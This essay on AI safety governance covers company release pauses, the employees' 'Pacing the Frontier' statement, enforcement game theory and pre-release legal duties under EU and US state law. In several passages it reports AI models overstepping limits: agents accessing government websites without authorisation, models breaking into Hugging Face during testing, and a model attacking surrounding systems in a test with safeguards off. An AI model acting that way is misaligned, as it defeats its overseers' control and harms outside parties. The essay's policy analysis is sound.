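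OpenAI does seem to have used the time. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse roughly one request in twelve, though OpenAI has further filters behind it. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, with the usual safeguards switched off, the older model tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI published these figures two days before the release. Six days after the release, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Customers should have had this important caveat on the first day.

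On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report and said that it would not need to pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It argued that those safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. But the report also described a stronger model, "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of that model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

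Anthropic's safeguards may really have been better, or OpenAI may have become stricter after a serious scare. Outsiders had little way to tell, because each company had written its own rules and judged for itself whether it had followed them.

OpenAI stopped again in September, when it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. A week later, on 28 September, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

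The September delay is better evidence for self-restraint than the August one because it came the day before Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward moment to have no new model to show. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. He also said such decisions shouldn't rest solely on a company's voluntary process and that outsiders need a way to find out how the company made them.

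### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI lets itself lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release because such a release would raise the risk to everybody and leave OpenAI's safeguards with less to prevent. Suppose the safeguards would stop 100 attacks a year if OpenAI were the only seller. Once a careless rival sells the same capability, most attackers will use the rival's product, and OpenAI's safeguards might stop only 10 attacks a year while inconveniencing as many honest customers as before.

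To use the clause, OpenAI must, among other conditions, "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and publish information showing that OpenAI is still more protective than the rival. But the clause still ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful competitor. Several reductions, each too small to matter by itself, could also add up to a large one. OpenAI did not cite the clause in any of its three posts on Astra that summer.

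Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to halt. Anthropic (2026) cited the collective action problem and practical trouble with the old policy, whose thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

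Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the mood in Washington had moved towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models. A study by the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security against theft by foreign governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the higher levels in ways that were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

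Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing staff to build filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, which were working by May 2025 at a reasonable cost. By its own account, though, the company restructured the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very hard, and a pledge that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep is much less useful than it first appears.

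Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither commitment covers a close race in which even one rival is careless, or is careful but can't prove it. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

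The objection that no company can slow down alone and stay competitive is therefore partly right. OpenAI's August delay of its Astra model suggests that a leading company can do so for four weeks, but nothing in the episode shows that one could for six months. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a possible guide to handling safety concerns. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, whether by choice or because a company has to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that it will take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to keep humans in charge.

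### "Pacing the Frontier"

If companies can slow down only a little by themselves, they might slow down more by agreement. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

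The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Pachocki of OpenAI; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By one early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior researchers signed at far higher rates.

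The statement drew this support partly because it was vague. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he believes survival depends on slowing down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of test environments today or machines that replace humanity later. Mowshowitz agreed the wording was ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to make it so.

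The state legislators' statement of 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, was much more direct. Its five signatories, from New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators thought coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe, though they did not see it as a replacement for government action. In July, by contrast, the companies' staff had asked a government to build the means of slowing down.

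More proposals followed that autumn, none of them binding. Pachocki wrote in September that international coordination should become a top priority for governments. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei both called for regulation and for independent tests before release, and that OpenAI representatives told reporters they had talked to Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and at the end of the month OpenAI set out a plan for limits that evolve over time.

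### Antitrust and verification

Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, warned that coordinating a slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues". US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back better products could look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work.

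Companies could reduce the legal risk by agreeing only to use the same safety tests, with each company then choosing its own launch date. That should be easier to defend than an agreement on the dates themselves. Congress could also exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law, which gives the companies a reason to want the government involved. American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers in either case, so many supporters of pacing also want a deal with China.

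Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheats, and the two-company example gives a rough idea of how good it must be. A company that secretly rushes a release earns 60 from it instead of 50. If its rival finds out, both go back to rushing and earn 40 each from then on. Cheating therefore gains a company 10 once, and getting caught costs it 10 on every later release. Let q be the chance of getting caught and n the number of later releases the company expects, supposing that nobody knows which will be the last. Cheating doesn't pay if

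q × n × 10 ≥ 10, or q ≥ 1/n

With ten releases still to come, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to keep both companies from breaking an agreement to slow down. With two, the chance must be at least 50%. If a company expects less than one more release that matters, even certain detection won't deter it from breaking the agreement.

Many of the people who want companies to pace themselves believe that AI may soon automate AI research. That would make an agreement to slow down harder to enforce, because a company that expects the next model to settle the race has little to fear from retaliation afterwards. Inspectors would have to catch the cheating before the model was finished, or a government would have to impose penalties much larger than lost profits. But fairly crude checks might be enough for ordinary releases.

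Those checks hardly exist yet. The July signatories say that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development, so they want work on them to start now. An inspector would need to know whether a company had stopped a training run and whether a model was safe enough for the company to continue. The second is probably harder. A Google DeepMind signatory who goes by Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". If companies can't establish this about their own models, an agreement can't simply require them to prove it to one another.

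### Whether the companies mean it

Some critics suspect that companies praise regulation to shape it. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, just as both prepared to go public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as military uses of AI.

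Critics can point to OpenAI's record. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest ones, arguing that such rules should be federal. Congress had passed no such rules, though OpenAI's preference for federal ones may have been sincere. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, was among the legislators who asked the companies for a pacing framework in September 2026.

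Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) defended the July signatories, writing that he had signed because he agreed with the statement and that he believed everyone he knew who signed was sincere. He is probably right about them, but their sincerity doesn't show what a company's lobbyists will do when a bill threatens one of its products.

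Jacob Coxon's resignation is harder to dismiss as marketing. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more cautious, and announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but thought the company was "locked in a race to get there first" because it believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He believes that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans.

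Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, largely agreed with him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for ensuring that an AI system more capable than humans would obey its creators. He thought the risk from current models was low.

Resignations can slow a company down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused in August. Several senior safety staff had left before the pause, including Heidecke, who had earlier defended the company's faster testing. This pressure works only while enough essential staff are worried and willing to leave.

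By November, some employees still at the companies were more worried than before. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic for *AI employees sound alarm*. They said many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could ever be safe to release. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are among the companies' thousands of staff.

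OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

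## The case for a legal duty to deliberate before release

A company that slows down alone can lose customers to one that doesn't, and an agreement among companies needs someone to enforce it. Supporters of a pre-release duty want the government to be the enforcer. Khandhadai (2025), in *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI*, argues that AI companies should owe a duty of care before their products reach the market, just as car makers must look for dangers while developing a car. Legislators can't predict every harm, but they can require the people who know the product best to look for harms. The law would also bind every company, "not just the responsible ones".

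The argument has four premises:

1. Competition penalises a company that takes more care than its rivals.
2. Conscience, reputation and liability don't remove that penalty.
3. A rule that binds all competitors does remove it.
4. Lawmakers can write the rule so that a company has to think in order to meet it.

If all four premises are true, a law can get companies to deliberate when little else reliably will. But someone could accept all four and still oppose the duty, because the deliberation might do more harm than good.

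### Testing the premises

Customers penalise carelessness, which is the usual objection to the claim that competition penalises care, but they can only respond to what they can see. A bank may well pay more for a model that doesn't leak its accounts, because it can test for leaks before it signs a contract. A fifteen-year-old has no way to test beforehand whether a chatbot will harm her friendships over the following months. The penalty for care should therefore be largest where the harm is slow or hidden, or falls on people who aren't customers.

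OpenAI's two delays of its Astra models in 2026 are the best evidence that conscience and reputation can be enough without a legal duty. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, thinks they usually aren't. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies have already broken some of theirs. Liability leaves gaps where victims can't or don't sue, and rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Conscience may still have some effect, but a conscientious company loses little from a law that requires what it already does. Wiener used this argument to promote SB 1047, saying it asked the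 large companies "to do what they've already committed to doing", as quoted by CIO Dive.

In the two-company example, a common rule could remove the penalty for taking care. Rushing gains a company 10 whatever its rival does, so an expected fine of more than 10 makes care the better choice for both. If regulators catch only one rushed release in four, the fine must exceed 40. With a large enough fine, both companies take care and earn 50 each instead of 40, before compliance costs, so they have a selfish reason to want the rule.

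If the rule binds only one company, however, that company earns 30 and its rival earns 60, which is the objection about China. Supporters can reply that a country can bind everyone who sells there, just as a foreign drug company needs American approval to sell in America. That works well for a phone app but badly for a model that anyone can download, and it doesn't address competition for customers elsewhere or between armies.

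The hardest premise to defend is that a law can make companies think. It can make them produce documents, but a lawyer or a chatbot could write those without anybody reconsidering the product. Supporters reply that some questions are hard to answer without thought. A company can answer "Did you test for self-harm?" with a yes, but someone has to think before it can honestly say which users it is most likely to hurt, what it changed for their sake and what finding would have stopped the launch. The AI Now Institute expects record-keeping duties to make firms examine their own practices. It also cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. So a good rule is possible, but officials may fail to write one.

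### Five duties and one chatbot

Suppose a start-up plans a companion chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds, built on another company's model. The chatbot remembers what users tell it and messages them if they have been silent for a day. The team judges every feature by how many minutes users spend talking to the chatbot. In a small trial, the heaviest users were the loneliest, and many of them talked to it after midnight. Nobody at the start-up has asked whether these heavy users now see their friends less.

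A law could impose any of five duties on this company, listed here from weakest to strongest. Most real bills combine several.

| Duty | Who checks | If the company fails | What the duty forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | Readers, and a regulator if someone complains | A fine | Evidence |
| Make and sign an assessment | The officer who signs, then a regulator or court | A fine or a court order | Some deliberation |
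| Obtain outside review | An independent evaluator | Criticism on the record | Evidence, and deliberation if the evaluator can question the decision |
| Wait a fixed time | Anyone with a calendar | A fine for releasing early | Delay |
| Obtain approval | A government agency | No release | Evidence and delay, with much of the deliberation at the agency |

Six members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers introduce law to establish oversight of advanced AI* (2026). One provision would require the developer of a frontier model to publish a report, before or at release, on the model's intended uses, the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, and how far outsiders took part. A company that didn't publish the report, or knowingly misled readers, could pay up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

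Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a stricter rule in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers of advanced systems would have to give information to the Department of Energy before release, and anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) says they proposed it because the risks were growing "unchecked and underreported". Dario Amodei of Anthropic didn't endorse this bill, but he has urged Congress to make companies disclose, before release, their testing methods and plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

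The start-up could meet a reporting duty without learning anything new. It could truthfully report that it had tested how the chatbot responds to talk of self-harm in 500 conversations, with good results. The report wouldn't mention the chatbot's effect on friendships because nobody had studied it. A required section on sleep and friendships would at least expose the gap, but the start-up could write "not tested" there and launch immediately.

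SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is the best-known attempt to make developers assess a model and sign the assessment before release. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

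The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement describing the possible harms and how the signer had checked that the company was complying. But the company could submit the first statement up to 30 days after release, too late to prevent the release. If a violation hurt someone or put the public in imminent danger, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty would be at most $10 million, which a company might be willing to pay to launch a month early. The state could also seek a court order against the company, and the cost of that would be harder to plan for.

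Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported California's SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored it. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The start-up's chief executive would probably ask more questions if she had to sign an assessment before launch. Someone would have to write down why the chatbot messages teenagers who have stopped replying, and might notice that the real purpose is to increase the time they spend using it. The team might then turn those messages off at night, or altogether. But the team, whose members all want to launch, would still decide what counted as harm.

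The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed their published frameworks. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The organisation would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

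A legal right of access would help evaluators a lot. In July 2026, some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, said companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". But yearly audits and six-monthly reports aren't tied to particular releases, so a company could launch a model between them.

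Altman asked for independent audits in his 2023 Senate testimony. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose compulsory audits, compulsory impact statements and licensing, and call the combination a recipe for "technological stagnation", as quoted by the AI Now Institute.

A child psychologist assigned to judge whether the start-up's tests were adequate would ask why nobody had followed the users for three months, whereas an auditor who checked only compliance would just count the 500 test conversations. The start-up would have to answer the psychologist, but it could still launch unless the law also let her stop it.

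**Waiting a fixed time.** Companies planning a large merger in the United States must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. None of the main proposals for a pre-release duty relies on waiting alone, which is sensible, because a fixed wait leaves companies with as much reason as before to finish quickly. If one company finishes its product on 1 March and its rival finishes on 15 March, a 30-day wait means they launch on 31 March and 14 April, and the first is still two weeks ahead.

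The 30 days would give an employee who was worried about the midnight users time to persuade her colleagues, even if the start-up used the month for advertising. If the notice were public, parents and doctors could object too. A waiting period is more useful when someone has the job of reading an assessment before it ends.

**Obtaining approval.** Many supporters of requiring approval before release take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It finds that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the riskiest class of medical device and might do as much harm. The institute wants developers to prove their case for approval before a model goes on sale, with outside audits and a second approval for high-risk uses.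 It also wants the regulator to be funded at least as well as those for aviation or nuclear power. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, for example, has more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million.

The AI Now Institute agrees that approval is potentially the strongest point at which to intervene, because the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. But it thinks approval suits finished applications much better than the models they are built on, since nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. This seems right, at least for harms like those of the chatbot, which depend on who is using it and why. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

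*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is more cautious, although it is one of the best-known sources of the licensing idea. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper recommends safety standards first, then compulsory reporting and an authority that can punish companies for breaking the rules. It reserves licences for the highest-risk AI, where other measures look inadequate. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and that hasty rules could become fixed before anyone understood the technology.

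Opponents of an "FDA for AI" point out that people blame the FDA when an approved drug does harm but rarely when patients die waiting for one, so it becomes too cautious. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. This is a strong argument against copying drug trials but a much weaker one against a three-week review.

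Approval also gives officials power they can abuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress in August 2026, argued that the White House was already deciding when companies could release their best models, without a statute or public rules. A president could use such a power to delay a critic's model and approve an ally's. The think tank wants Congress to keep the power but define it, make its use public and let companies challenge it in court.

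An agency modelled on the FDA would ask whether the chatbot was helpful as well as safe. To answer, the start-up might have to compare several hundred users with similar teenagers over a school term. It would then find out about the friendships, whereas a general duty to report or wait would let it avoid finding out. But it might run out of money before the study ended, and if the chatbot turned out to help lonely teenagers, they would have gone a term without it. Staff who need an agency's permission may also focus on persuading the agency, and stop asking questions once it approves the product.

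For most products, the best of these options is probably to require a signed assessment before release that an outsider can challenge. The wait should be just long enough for the challenge and the company's reply. This makes the company think through the release and answer objections. Requiring approval makes more sense where a mistake could be catastrophic or impossible to reverse.

### Which products should the duty cover?

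Neither SB 1047 nor the FRONTIER Act would have required anyone to consider the risk to a lonely teenager. SB 1047 would not have covered the start-up, which hadn't trained a $100 million model. The bill also defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or something comparably grave. The FRONTIER Act also concentrates on disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

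In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to this focus on size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Still, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted".

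His criticism is right about the chatbot, whose danger has little to do with the computing power behind it. It is less convincing about catastrophes. A model that summarises emails for one customer may help another attack a power grid, so an assessment of the first use alone would miss the danger. A sensible law would probably use the model's capabilities as the trigger for catastrophic risks and the product's use as the trigger for harm to its users.

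Newsom also wanted rules to rest on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that his bill lacked such evidence. A California State Assembly analysis quotes a warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. A duty to assess is a reasonable response to both risks, since it produces some of the missing evidence and commits the state to less than a ban would.

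### Harm before release

Some evaluators think release is the wrong moment for any of these duties. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted by Axios. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He added that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they themselves have used the model.

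The objection is correct for frontier models, but it supports starting the duty earlier, and there are legal precedents for doing so. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that companies might need a licence to develop the riskiest models as well as to release them, because thieves could steal a model, or the company could use it, before its release. They noted that experimental aircraft need special certification before test flights in the United States, and that most people who hold certain dangerous germs must register and accept inspections.

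SB 1047 also required developers to act before training began. They had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down quickly, and write a safety protocol specifying when they would do so. They also had to assess the model before using it for anything other than training or reasonable evaluation. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, so if the bill had been law and had covered those models, the duties before training would have applied, but the duty to assess the model before use might not have. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to closing this gap. Its licensed reviewers would also examine risks from internal use, and large developers would send the government a summary of those risks, normally every three months.

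Duties at earlier stages need a different design. Before training, nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so a company can deliberate about its precautions but not much about the model itself. It learns more as training goes on, and could sensibly deliberate again when staff first let the model run code or reach the internet, and when they first use it for their own work. Companies run far more experiments than they release products, so requiring a government permit for each one would nearly halt research. A signed internal assessment, open to later inspection, is more practical. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has skipped one, but its employees can, which is why SB 1047 protected staff and contractors who reported violations. Anthropic appears to accept at least the principle, since its spokesperson told Mills in November that the company's responsibility "starts in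 training" and includes how it uses models itself.

For the companion chatbot, deliberation should still come before release, because the harm comes from teenagers using it. But the start-up's small trial was already a release, and some lonely teenagers had been having the midnight conversations for weeks before anyone noticed. The start-up should have done a brief assessment before the trial and a fuller one, using what the trial revealed, before the launch.

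## What the law requires before release

Most of the AI laws in force in December 2026 would require little of the start-up with the companion chatbot. Legislators in Europe and the American states wrote their pre-release rules mainly for the few companies that train the largest models, and mainly to prevent disasters. Those companies must now document a fair amount before they launch. But outside China, no statute requires a company to get government approval before releasing a new general-purpose model. When the US government stopped a release in June 2026, it used an export law.

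### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for models and for particular uses. The rules for models cover any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. By the time the model goes on the market, the company must have documents on how it trained and tested the model, information for businesses that want to build on it, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

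Companies with the most capable models have to do much more. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be well before training ends. It must also test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

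The Act does not specify how to do this. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out the steps, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties in some other way.

A company that follows the code first decides what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then examines at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation of people. It promises not to go ahead unless it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process or the company can't find anyone qualified.

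The company then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the company must explain why it is proceeding, under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold, and how it reached the decision, including any part outsiders played. The report is due by the day the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the full one within 15 working days.

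The AI Office doesn't have to read the report before the launch, so the report can't delay the launch. The Commission's powers apply afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This year's amendments to the Act didn't change the 2 August date, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website.

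The same amendments, made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or marking exams. These rules were due on 2 August 2026 and are now due on 2 December 2027. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* sets out for Slovenian companies.

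When the high-risk rules apply, the provider will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, arrange for human oversight, and sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. The provider will usually check conformity itself, but an outside body will have to do so for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification, which can't go on sale without the certificate. Public bodies, and banks that use AI to judge credit, will also have to identify which groups of people a system might harm before they first use it.

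A companion chatbot isn't on the high-risk list. The start-up would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine and obey the Act's bans, including one on systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A second set of bans, on AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The ban on exploiting age doesn't require the company to consider whether its midnight messages to lonely teenagers are covered, though a careful company would.

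The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires a company to assess the risks to people before it processes their data in a way likely to put them at high risk. A product that stores what thousands of teenagers confide to it would almost certainly need such an assessment. The company must describe the risks and what it will do about them and, where appropriate, ask the people affected for their views. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection regulator, which has up to eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. A company that skips the assessment can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher.

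Regulators have used data protection law against a companion chatbot, though only after its release. In February 2023 Italy's regulator ordered Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company did nothing effective to keep children from using it. The regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

### California, New York and Illinois

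After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and put most duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that builds an equally capable model with less computing power may not be covered.

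A company must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and any restrictions before or when it releases the model. A large company must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The threshold for "catastrophic" is the same as in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. Large companies also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, which would give it at least some information about models that are never released to the public.

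The law's main advance on voluntary promises is that it requires a large company to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignores its own rules to meet a launch date breaks the law. But the company still writes those rules. SB 53 would let it drop a pledge to halt, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
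|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | Every year |
| **Can the state refuse a release?** | No | No | No |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois is the first state to require outside auditors to check whether a company has complied with its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. However, a company that promised little in its framework can pass easily. Because the audits are annual, an auditor may first look at a release eleven months after it happened, when the company may already have replaced the model.

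The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act into line with California's SB 53. SB 53 also omits the signed statement that SB 1047 would have required from a senior executive.

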